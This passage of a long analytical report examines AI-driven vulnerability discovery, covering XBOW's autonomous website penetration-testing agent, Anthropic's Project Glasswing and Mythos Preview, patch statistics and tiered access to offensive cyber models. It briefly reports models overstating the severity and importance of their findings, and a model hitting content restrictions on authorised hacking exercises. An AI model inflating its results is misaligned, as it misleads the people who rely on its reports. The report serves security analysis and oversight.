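Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Theori sells its system, now called Xint, to businesses that want their products tested. In September 2026, DARPA chose Xint.io, apparently the same business, for work on messaging software used by the military (Business Wire, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications*, 2026). Trail of Bits has decided not to sell Buttercup, but it sells security consulting, and a customer who hires consultants has less need for a scan from an AI company.

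Trail of Bits has since moved toward using the AI companies' tools. In June 2026 it launched Patch the Planet, a project with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes engineers working full-time on 19 projects with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model OpenAI adapted for security work. OpenAI is paying for roughly 20 trillion tokens to scan open-source and private code, according to Digital Trends' *The maker of ChatGPT wants to make open source projects less of a security bargain*. That is about 1,500 times what Buttercup processed in the DARPA final. Maintainers who receive this subsidy don't have to worry about the price of tokens, but Brunson's warning still applies to everyone who pays full price.

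The project used a lot of labour as well as tokens. Trail of Bits put a fifth of its workforce into the opening sprint, and its engineers review every finding before a maintainer sees it. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 public pull requests, or proposed code changes, and 37 merged patches, some of which add tests and security tools as well as fixing bugs. Selected maintainers get a Trail of Bits engineer for a full week. At consulting rates, that costs many times the $50 of model use that Atlantis was allowed for each project in the OSS-CRS trial.

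## XBOW: a commercial agent that tests live websites

In a penetration test, a company pays outsiders to attack its systems and report how they got in. These tests are also expensive because of the consultants' time. XBOW, a start-up founded by former GitHub employee Oege de Moor, sells an AI agent that runs such tests on websites. The customer provides little more than a web address, and XBOW supplies the models, the harness and the checks. If this works well, an organisation could rent something close to evaluation-grade elicitation instead of building it.

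### Attacking a running site

XBOW's agent sends requests to a running site and studies the replies, as an outside attacker would. Security testers call this black-box testing, or white-box testing if they also have the source code. Big Sleep and the contest systems work mainly from source code, and they confirm most flaws by making a copy of the program crash.

A running site can have flaws that nobody would spot by reading its code. Ziegler (2026) points out in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that a site can combine safe code with a safe component in an unsafe way. Other flaws come from how the owner configured or installed the site.

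Sanitizers miss most website flaws, so XBOW also has to confirm flaws in other ways, with separate checks for different types. One common type, cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company confirms this type by opening the page in an automated browser and checking that the code runs.

Some flaws have no such test. Michiel Prins co-founded HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, he said that AI has trouble with loopholes in a workflow, because finding them requires understanding what the application is for. For example, if a shop can refund the same order twice, each request may look normal.

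### How XBOW divides the work

*XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes the harness, in which a central coordinator decides which leads to follow and tracks what the agents have learned about the site. The agents specialise in different types of flaw. They use tools that XBOW's engineers designed for language models, which have difficulty operating the tools of human testers. The model explores the site and writes the attack, and programs called validators then check whether the attack worked.

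Some validators use a language model and others are ordinary code. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who also works at XBOW, prefers ordinary code because he doesn't trust a language model that reports a vulnerability, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. But when XBOW switched to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an ordinary-code validator wrongly accepted some of the model's cross-site scripting results, and the engineers had to update it. De Moor told CyberScoop that between 0% and 10% of findings were false, depending on the type of flaw.

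Testing a live website is riskier than testing on AISI's simulated networks because a careless command could damage a business. According to XBOW's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a "safety judge" reviews each action before it runs, and a second check blocks destructive commands.

### The 2024 comparison with human testers

XBOW first drew wide attention with a contest against people. The company commissioned penetration-testing firms to write 104 new tasks, each with a flag to capture. It then hired five professional testers, from a junior to a principal with more than 20 years' experience, and gave each of them 40 hours. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (De Moor, 2024) reports that the principal tester and XBOW each solved 85% of the tasks, while the next-best person solved 59%. The five testers together solved 87.5%, only three tasks more than XBOW alone.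 The principal tester did best on the hardest tasks.

XBOW took 28 minutes, an average of 16 seconds per task, so it must have worked on many tasks at once. Comparing the cost of the run with the cost of 40 hours of a consultant's time would have been fairer than comparing the times, but de Moor doesn't say what the run cost.

XBOW later released the tasks, and other developers found unintended hints in them. The documentation for Shannon, a rival tool, lists descriptive variable names, code comments, file names and application titles that revealed the type of flaw. Most of these hints are visible only in the source code, which wasn't available in the 2024 black-box tests, so they probably inflated later white-box scores more than XBOW's own. After its developers removed the hints, Shannon solved 100 of the 104 tasks (96%), but it had the source code, so its score can't be compared with XBOW's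 85%. Several tools can now solve nearly all the tasks, which makes the tasks of little use for judging the agents of 2026.

### First place on HackerOne

In June 2025 XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. The companies on HackerOne were judging reports about their own live sites, which made this a much better test than the 104 tasks. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and published what became of most of them:

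| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted, in most cases without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative", meaning noted but not treated as a flaw to fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

XBOW wrote in the same article that the companies had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures don't support that. Companies had ruled on 886 reports and accepted 433, or 49%, as both real and new. Counting duplicates as real raises the share to 72%. XBOW adds that many "informative" reports described flaws that a company's rules excluded, such as those in other firms' software. That is a reasonable defence of the agent's technical skill, but company staff still had to read those reports.

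The severity ratings are also hard to interpret. XBOW says that companies rated 296 of its 885 reports from the previous 90 days as high or critical. Since they had accepted only 433 reports in total, more than half of the 885 ratings must belong to reports they had not accepted. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW's average impact score was around 17 on a scale that runs to 50, which suggests mostly low and medium severity. De Moor disputed the view that the agent found only simple flaws.

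HackerOne's ranking rewards the number of valid reports as well as their severity, so a system that can run around the clock has an advantage. XBOW increased that advantage by scoring possible targets and concentrating on the promising ones. It also had investors, while most of its competitors were individuals. HackerOne began listing companies and individuals separately that August, according to its *Hacking in the Age of AI*. The ranking is good evidence that the agent can find real flaws in many unfamiliar sites. But customers who pay for a penetration test care about how thoroughly it would test a single site, and the ranking gives little evidence of that because nobody counted the flaws it missed.

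People did more of the work than XBOW's phrase "no human input" implies. They helped interpret each company's rules, and XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne required. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers adjusted the system. De Moor told CyberScoop that the rewards did not cover the cost of running the agent. Waisman (2025) says in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company later ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, then stopped pursuing the ranking to focus on paying customers.

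### GPT-5 in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its tests showed that the model was about as good at hacking as the older o3. But on XBOW's internal benchmark, GPT-5 raised the share of tasks XBOW's agent solved to 79%, from 55% with a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In a short trial on live sites, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets as before.

De Moor and Ziegler present this as proof that their platform unlocked skills OpenAI had missed. The comparison is less direct than Naptime's. XBOW kept its harness and changed the model, so the rise from 55% to 79% measures how much better GPT-5 was than its predecessors in that harness, not what the harness added to GPT-5. But XBOW had also tried o3 and got little from it, so GPT-5, which seemed no better than o3 in OpenAI's set-up, was clearly better in XBOW's. OpenAI had warned that its scores were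 probably lower bounds because other set-ups might get more from the model.

The same article shows why a harness needs regular attention. Early reasoning models, which think at length before acting, made XBOW's agent worse. DeepSeek R1, for example, reasoned for many minutes and concluded that a flaw existed before it had sent the site any requests, then wrote an elaborate attack on pages that didn't exist. GPT-5 instead combined exploration and attack in long sequences of commands.

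### Mythos Preview with and without the live site

Anthropic invited XBOW to test Claude Mythos Preview around March 2026, before giving the model to a limited group of defenders. XBOW assigned ten of its experts to the test. Its main benchmark uses open-source web applications with known flaws, frozen at the vulnerable version, and has XBOW's agents attack them. The model gets 80 actions, each a command or a script, and passes only if it finds a validated way to exploit the flaw.

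Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. In an earlier article on the benchmark, *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 10%. If the tasks were the same, Mythos Preview also missed about 10%, which makes it roughly level with GPT-5.5, a model that was going on general sale. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, notes that AISI also found the two models comparable. One weakness of the benchmark is that it uses flaws that were already public, so a newer model's training data may have included information about some of them.

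XBOW tried Mythos Preview both in Claude Code and in its own agents. In interactive use, staff gave the model source code with little guidance, and within a week it had found "quite a few" new flaws in open-source software. One tester said it came closer than any earlier model to working when simply told to go and find something. The benchmark scores come from XBOW's agents, and Ziegler doesn't give scores for the same tasks in both set-ups, so it is unknown how much XBOW's harness added to the model's performance.

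A related trial took away one source of information at a time. Losing the live site hurt performance more than losing the source code, even though every flaw in the benchmark is visible in the code and a good enough reader could in principle find it there. Without the live site, Mythos Preview's performance fell less than other models' did, but it still fell greatly. XBOW sells live testing and so has a commercial interest in this result, but the result fits the Naptime example, in which GPT-4 corrected a near miss once it could run the program.

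The model was less impressive at judging its own work. It rejected more false alarms than many earlier models, but it sometimes threw out real flaws because the evidence didn't match its instructions exactly, and it tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings. XBOW also asked it whether borderline scripts were safe to run on a customer's site. It was right 77.8% of the time, against 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 90.1% with prompts XBOW had tuned for it. A vendor can manage this problem by giving the safety check to a different model, but someone running Mythos Preview alone might not know the check was needed.

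Other companies with early access to such models had similar experiences. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and picked out the exploitable flaws from the other findings. The vendors all sell security products or expertise, but they were also advertising their access to the model, so they had no obvious reason to play it down.

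### Cheaper models, more attempts

Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. Ziegler found that XBOW could often get better results for the same money by letting GPT-5.5 work for longer. Two months later, XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle of the AI Security Market* reported that xAI's Grok 4.5 solved about 93% of the benchmark, slightly more than Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 solved in the same number of steps. At around $1 per task, Grok 4.5 solved about 75%, compared with 65% for the next-best models, and at a few dollars per task it solved close to 90%. With a budget of only a few cents per task, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 was the better choice.

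This is a recent change. Ziegler told CyberScoop, in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, that half a year earlier an open-source model would have got lost on a long task, so extra attempts would have been wasted. A defender without access to the most restricted models now loses less than headlines about those models suggest, provided it has a harness for running other models, though attackers can make the same saving.

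XBOW's published results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. In early December, the newest model in *AI Evaluation*, the company's list of articles, was Grok 4.7, and the list had no entry for GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Other testers have measured a large advance since the summer. On a set of long attack scenarios, Irregular recorded an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. XBOW's benchmark has little room left to show such an advance, because GPT-5.5 already missed only a tenth of the flaws in it, and very few when it had the source code.

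### What customers pay

Model use costs a few dollars per flaw, a small part of what a customer pays. XBOW's only public list price is $50,000 for a 12-month package of credits on AWS. XBOW does not disclose how many credits a test uses, either in the listing or on its website, according to Sood (2026), in *XBOW Pricing in 2026*. Sood works for a competitor, CodeAnt AI, but gives the fullest history of XBOW's prices, and the AWS listing confirms the current price.

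| Service | Published price in 2026 |
|---|---|
| XBOW, single tests (withdrawn in July) | $4,000 or $8,000 per test |
| XBOW, current | $50,000 for a year's credits, or a private quote |
| Aikido Security | Typically $4,000 for one application |
| Intruder | From $3,500 per test |
| Amazon's own testing agent | $50 per task-hour, no minimum |
| Shannon | About $16 in model costs, run by the user |

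The single test was the product best suited to a small company. When it went on sale in November 2025, XBOW said the $4,000 starting price would let "companies of all sizes" test early and often, and compared it with the $10,000 to $35,000 that a traditional test often costs. A business with one website and one audit to pass now has to negotiate a quote or go elsewhere. It has plenty of alternatives, but they can also be expensive. AWS charges for the combined time of tasks that run in parallel, so its agent would cost $4,000 after 80 task-hours, which could take only a day or two.

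XBOW says that more than 200 security teams use its product, which suggests that its customers are mostly organisations that employ security staff. The one customer review on AWS, from November 2026, is by someone at a company that sells online software and has its own security engineers. The reviewer said XBOW had significantly reduced the engineers' workload and took five to ten minutes to set up. The reviewer also found that it worked better with more information about the application, and wanted clearer guidance on how to provide it. One anonymous review is weak evidence, but it suggests that customers still have to do some of the tuning.

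### Sharing the cost of elicitation

Much of XBOW's elicitation costs the same however many customers it has. The company has to build each validator only once, and ten experts can assess a new model for all of them. Even a routine upgrade takes some work. XBOW (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently from earlier versions and might need different prompts. If 200 customers each bought one package, XBOW would take in $10 million a year, enough to pay for a research team that few of them could afford alone. XBOW also raised $75 million from investors in June 2025, so current customers may not be paying the full cost.

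A vendor can share access to models as well. XBOW tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 before their general release, and in April 2026 it promised that customers could run tests on GPT-5.5 as soon as OpenAI opened it to other companies' software. People who work directly with the models have less certain access. *Pentest Tests*, by the blogger raesene, describes a small independent trial in which Opus 4.6 completed all six hacking exercises, while the newer Opus 4.7 completed four and hit content restrictions on the other two.

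So a vendor can spread the cost of elicitation across its customers. Of the six conditions, expert tuning and automatic verification are the easiest to share, while the budget for attempts still depends on what each customer pays. Sharing also works only where customers have similar systems. Websites are similar enough for one set of validators to work on thousands of them, but XBOW doesn't test internal networks or medical devices, and the volunteer's document library has no website to attack. The hospital could have XBOW test its patient portal. It would receive working proof of each flaw and free retests after each repair, but its own staff or whoever sold it the portal would have to make the repairs.

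## Project Glasswing: the strongest model for selected defenders

XBOW can share its validators and its experts' work among many customers, but not a model that the developer refuses to release. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a group of chosen defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Naptime and the contest systems got more out of models that other people could also buy, while Glasswing gave a better model to organisations that already had their own tools and experts.

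Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell. According to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Without them, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily than before. Anthropic also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, so it wanted to give the defenders of the most important software a head start.

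*Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists eleven participants, mostly large technology and security companies such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, but also JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had the model in the first weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, wrote that the best security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams, and that Glasswing would give maintainers such tools for free. Most of the named participants, however, could already afford them.

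### How much of the Firefox result came from the model

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic says this is more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

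The model may not have been the only difference between the two searches. Anthropic doesn't say how long the second search took, how many runs it needed or how much of the browser it covered. Mozilla's engineers had practice from the first search. Anthropic and its partners also built a harness and sets of instructions for Mythos Preview, though it is unclear whether Mozilla used them.

An invented example shows why we can't separate these causes using the count alone. Suppose Firefox contained 1,000 flaws, and one search with the older model had a 2.2% chance of finding each of them. One search would find about 22. By the formula for repeated attempts, 14 independent searches would find 1 − 0.978^14 of the flaws, or about 270. Fourteen searches with the old model could then produce the same count as one search with a much better model. Real searches overlap more than this because some flaws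 are far harder to find than others, so the old model would probably need many more than 14. A partner with a large budget could still pay for a lot of searches.

The comparison may also understate Mythos Preview's ability. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, which were presumably the easiest for a model to spot, so Mythos Preview had to look for harder ones.

XBOW's tests used the same harness for both models and showed a real difference between them, although the benchmark could not have shown a tenfold rise because the older model already found most of the flaws. But Naptime had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score many times over without changing the model, so a large jump can also come from the set-up. The better model probably explains a good part of Mozilla's result, but measuring how much would require running Opus 4.6 on the same code with the same set-up and budget as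 Mythos Preview.

Other partners' reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical, and thought the false-alarm rate was lower than that of human testers. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. But they had received the new model at the same time as credits to run it, and had presumably assigned more staff to the search.

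### The open-source scan in May

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimate how serious each finding was. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then tried to reproduce findings the model had rated high or critical.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
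| Of those 6,202, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Real flaws that were high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| High or critical reports sent to maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical reports with a patch | 75 |

An accuracy of 90.6% is impressive for a search on this scale, but it applies only to findings that the model had rated as serious and might not hold for the other 16,817 candidates. The severity ratings were less reliable, since about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates rated serious and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

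The 530 reports don't all come from the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a review, so Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unchecked findings, 175 of which the model rated as serious. Anthropic also had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported.

The 75 patches cover only serious flaws, so they can't be compared directly with the 23,019 candidates. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's totals for all severities on the same date: 1,596 reports to 281 projects, and 97 patches. Maintainers had by then patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them and 6% of all reported flaws.

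Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded. Several had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

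### From May to November

By November 2, the dashboard's count had grown to 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). The security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, replied to 3,635 and patched 629. The share of reports patched had risen from 6% in May to 12%.

The 90 days had passed for every report in the May figures, so the first of Anthropic's three explanations had become much weaker. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those first 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch. Removing duplicates would lower that share, but overloaded maintainers now look like a much better explanation than the 90-day period.

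Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the rate of reports, and the security firms have yet to review five-sixths of the candidates. Reporting is also a bottleneck. Of the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed, only 1,862 had reached maintainers after this review. Some of the rest were duplicates, or flaws that the maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

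The other 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of the headline figure, went straight to maintainers without an independent check, so an unknown share of them may be false alarms. For those projects, maintainers do the triage instead of firms paid by Anthropic.

### 629 patches or 217?

A week after the update, VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and their exploitation, published a much lower number. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counts 217 fixed flaws among 37,966 findings and says this looks like "a staggering failure".

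Both figures come from Anthropic. The 629 is from its dashboard, which gives totals, and the 217 is from a ledger with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries: 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn, 193 not yet reported, 4,866 reported and 217 fixed. The last two add up to 5,083, four fewer than the number of reports on the dashboard. The two records therefore seem to cover the same reports, with about 400 flaws counted as patched on the dashboard but only as reported in the ledger.

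Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but timing probably accounts for some of it. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a flaw as patched once a fix has landed. The ledger omits the project's name until the disclosure window closes, and Anthropic's policy has been to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) matched the ledger's 202 fixed entries to 113 projects, which suggests that the ledger shows a flaw as fixed only after that wait.

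But the wait can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard already listed 421 patches in early September. By November 2 all of those were more than 45 days old, yet the ledger had gained only 15 fixed entries. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, and the ledger has evidently fallen behind.

Garrity's own tracking also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A catalogue entry doesn't prove that a fix exists, but projects often publish the two together. The figure of 629 is probably more accurate, though it may also miss some unannounced patches.

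The choice of denominator matters more than the choice between 629 and 217, because each one answers a different question.

| Question | Figures on November 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a finding real, once a security firm has checked it? | 6,009 of 6,376 | 94% |
| How much of the models' output have the firms checked? | 6,376 of 37,966 | 17% |
| How many reports to maintainers have led to a patch? | 629 of 5,087 | 12% |
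| How many candidates have led to a patch? | 629 of 37,966 | 1.7% |
| How many candidates does the ledger show as fixed? | 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% |

The 12% is the best measure of how maintainers are coping, because it includes only flaws they know about. The 1.7% covers every step from a candidate flaw to a repaired program. It is a fair measure of how much Anthropic's scan has improved software security so far, but a poor measure of the maintainers' work, because nearly 33,000 of the candidates never reached them. It also doesn't measure the model well, because a candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. The 0.6% reflects all of these delays plus the ledger's own. The 629 patches protect only users who have installed them.

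### What the critics get right

Garrity's best evidence is that Claude rates bugs as more severe than maintainers do. Among the ledger entries that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat many ordinary bugs as urgent. Reports that security firms haven't reviewed may be even worse. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of the download tool curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports.

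Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. Anthropic's ledger uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and lists a flaw as withdrawn if others already knew about it. The rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 between September and November therefore doesn't support Garrity's claim that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic holds on to them. The worry is still reasonable, because Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic says that models are increasingly rediscovering the same bugs.

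VulnCheck also asks how Anthropic's accuracy rate could rise from 91.4% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Anthropic counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will not fix as true positives, so these don't lower the rate. Changes to the recorded rejections may also explain part of the increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August totals as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed, which leaves 432 rejected. By November the number rejected had fallen to 367, although the firms had reviewed more findings, so Anthropic must have removed or reclassified some of the earlier rejections.

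Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Garrity sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that the flaws were dangerous and defenders fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) rejects the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. XBOW's results support this for GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos, but not for Opus 4.6. Schneier also finds "something fishy" in how few flaws have patches, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing the details.

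The ledger partly addresses that objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that a standard procedure computes from the full description. Outsiders can't recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text matches what Anthropic committed to. The hash doesn't show that a flaw is real or serious, and the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records. The ledger also leaves out everything the partners found in their own software.

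### Companies that fix their own code

Most of the flaws that Anthropic attributes to Glasswing are in the partners' own software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, compared with 5,500 from the open-source scans between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. Only some partners answered the survey that produced their total, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number, and the survey figure doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners have fixed.

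In the available figures, companies appear to fix flaws much faster than volunteers. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single release. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, an older, generally available model. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability.

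Anthropic says the difference arises because companies are fixing their own code, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who first has to receive a confidential report. The Firefox case suggests that having staff matters more than whether the code is open. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla employs engineers who can search the code, judge the results and ship the repair. Volunteer projects get the same kind of finding from outside and have to make time for it. The better model speeds up the search in both cases, but that helps only if someone is free to assess the findings and fix the code.

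Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers have before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting January 1, 2027. After a patch, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 to publish full details. It argues that the 90-day window assumed a bug would stay private for months, and that this no longer holds when several models can find the same bug. It also thinks AI can speed up fixes. Reports that no human has reviewed are exempt, and vendors can negotiate more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

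The reasoning is sound if attackers can soon find the same flaws. But many serious reports have already passed the 90-day deadline, and Anthropic is giving those projects another 30 days before it publishes. Unless maintainers fix flaws much faster, the shorter window will make more unpatched flaws public. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. FFmpeg's maintainers got less help than this with most of Google's reports.

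### Who can use the strongest models now

Access has widened in steps since April. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported the first expansion in early June, which added 150 organisations according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. On June 9 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, the filtered version for general sale. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

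Governments can also interrupt that access. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the US administration applied export controls to Fable 5 soon after its release, and Anthropic disabled customer access. By October its successor, Fable 5.1, was generally available. A defender who builds a security process around one restricted model risks losing access to it, a risk that users of open-weight models avoid.

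In August Anthropic tried a way to let more defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that most of the danger comes from users who can instruct the model directly. Security products could instead run the model in the background and show customers only a result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects find and repair flaws.

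The largest change came on October 6, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access, all of which include the Mythos models. The middle level is for red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with permission to test them.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Confirming and triaging flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
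| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

The requirements are much stricter after the first tier. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual can get Defense Access with a paid plan, a photo ID and a description of the work. Organisations also have to confirm that they have basic security controls, such as a second login step, and Anthropic will tighten these on December 15. Red Team Access requires background checks and evidence of professional skill, such as testing certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.

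Defense Access gives users much less freedom than evaluators have. The Hacker News reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of the 50 hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench both with no safeguards and under Red Team Access. Defense Access blocked 46 of the tasks, and without approval, the filters blocked all 50 at the first prompt. The tasks seem to be mostly offensive, so someone who only wants to confirm a flaw should be blocked less often, but Anthropic warns that even permitted work may sometimes trigger a block.

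The volunteer who maintains the document library could now apply for a Mythos model and expect an answer within two days, which was impossible in April. Eligible maintainers can also get six months of Anthropic's Ultra plan free. The hospital could apply for Defense Access too, but the hospital would need someone to use it. If it hired a security firm instead, the firm would need separate approval to work for clients, and the managed-service rules would let the hospital see only finished work that the firm's staff had reviewed.

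Defenders without approval can still use generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. The filters on those models block most other cyber work, including proving that a suspected flaw is real.

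## Packaged scanners, and how much expert tuning still adds

Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, runs the Mythos models in the background, so customers can have them search their code without applying for approval under the access tiers. OpenAI has a similar product called Codex Security. Both include a harness, instructions and checks that defenders would otherwise need their own engineers to build. How useful these are depends on how much expert tuning still improves the models of 2026, and test results on that are mixed.

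### Claude Security

Anthropic opened the scanner to every customer on its Enterprise plan on April 30, 2026, after hundreds of organisations had tried an earlier version. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) describes how a scan worked at launch. The user picked a code repository or one directory within it. Claude read the code and traced how data moved between files. A validation stage then re-examined each finding before anyone saw it. Each finding came with confidence and severity ratings, steps to reproduce the flaw, and patch instructions that the user could open in Claude Code.

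The roughly 2,100 patches from the first three weeks are more informative than a count of findings, but they don't show how many findings customers rejected. Anthropic says that by October, thousands of organisations had used the scanner to find over a million flaws. That figure counts findings, so it is weak evidence of how much software became safer.

Anthropic added Mythos 5 to the scanner in August. Since October, the scanner has done one deep scan and then checked later changes to the code, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*. It also drafts a threat model, a description of what attackers might target and how they could reach it, which the customer can edit. The scanner closes a finding when the flaw is fixed and reopens it if the flaw comes back. In December, Anthropic connected the scanner to GitHub's automation service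 so that it can review proposed changes before a team merges them, as Smith (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*.

Customers do some of the tuning through the threat model. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the software company Vanta, told Anthropic that the scanner found logic flaws that Vanta's other tools missed. But the findings matched Vanta's priorities only after its staff added their own risk policy to the threat model, with a focus on what outsiders could reach. Writing that policy requires knowledge of the system and its risks, but no skill with prompts.

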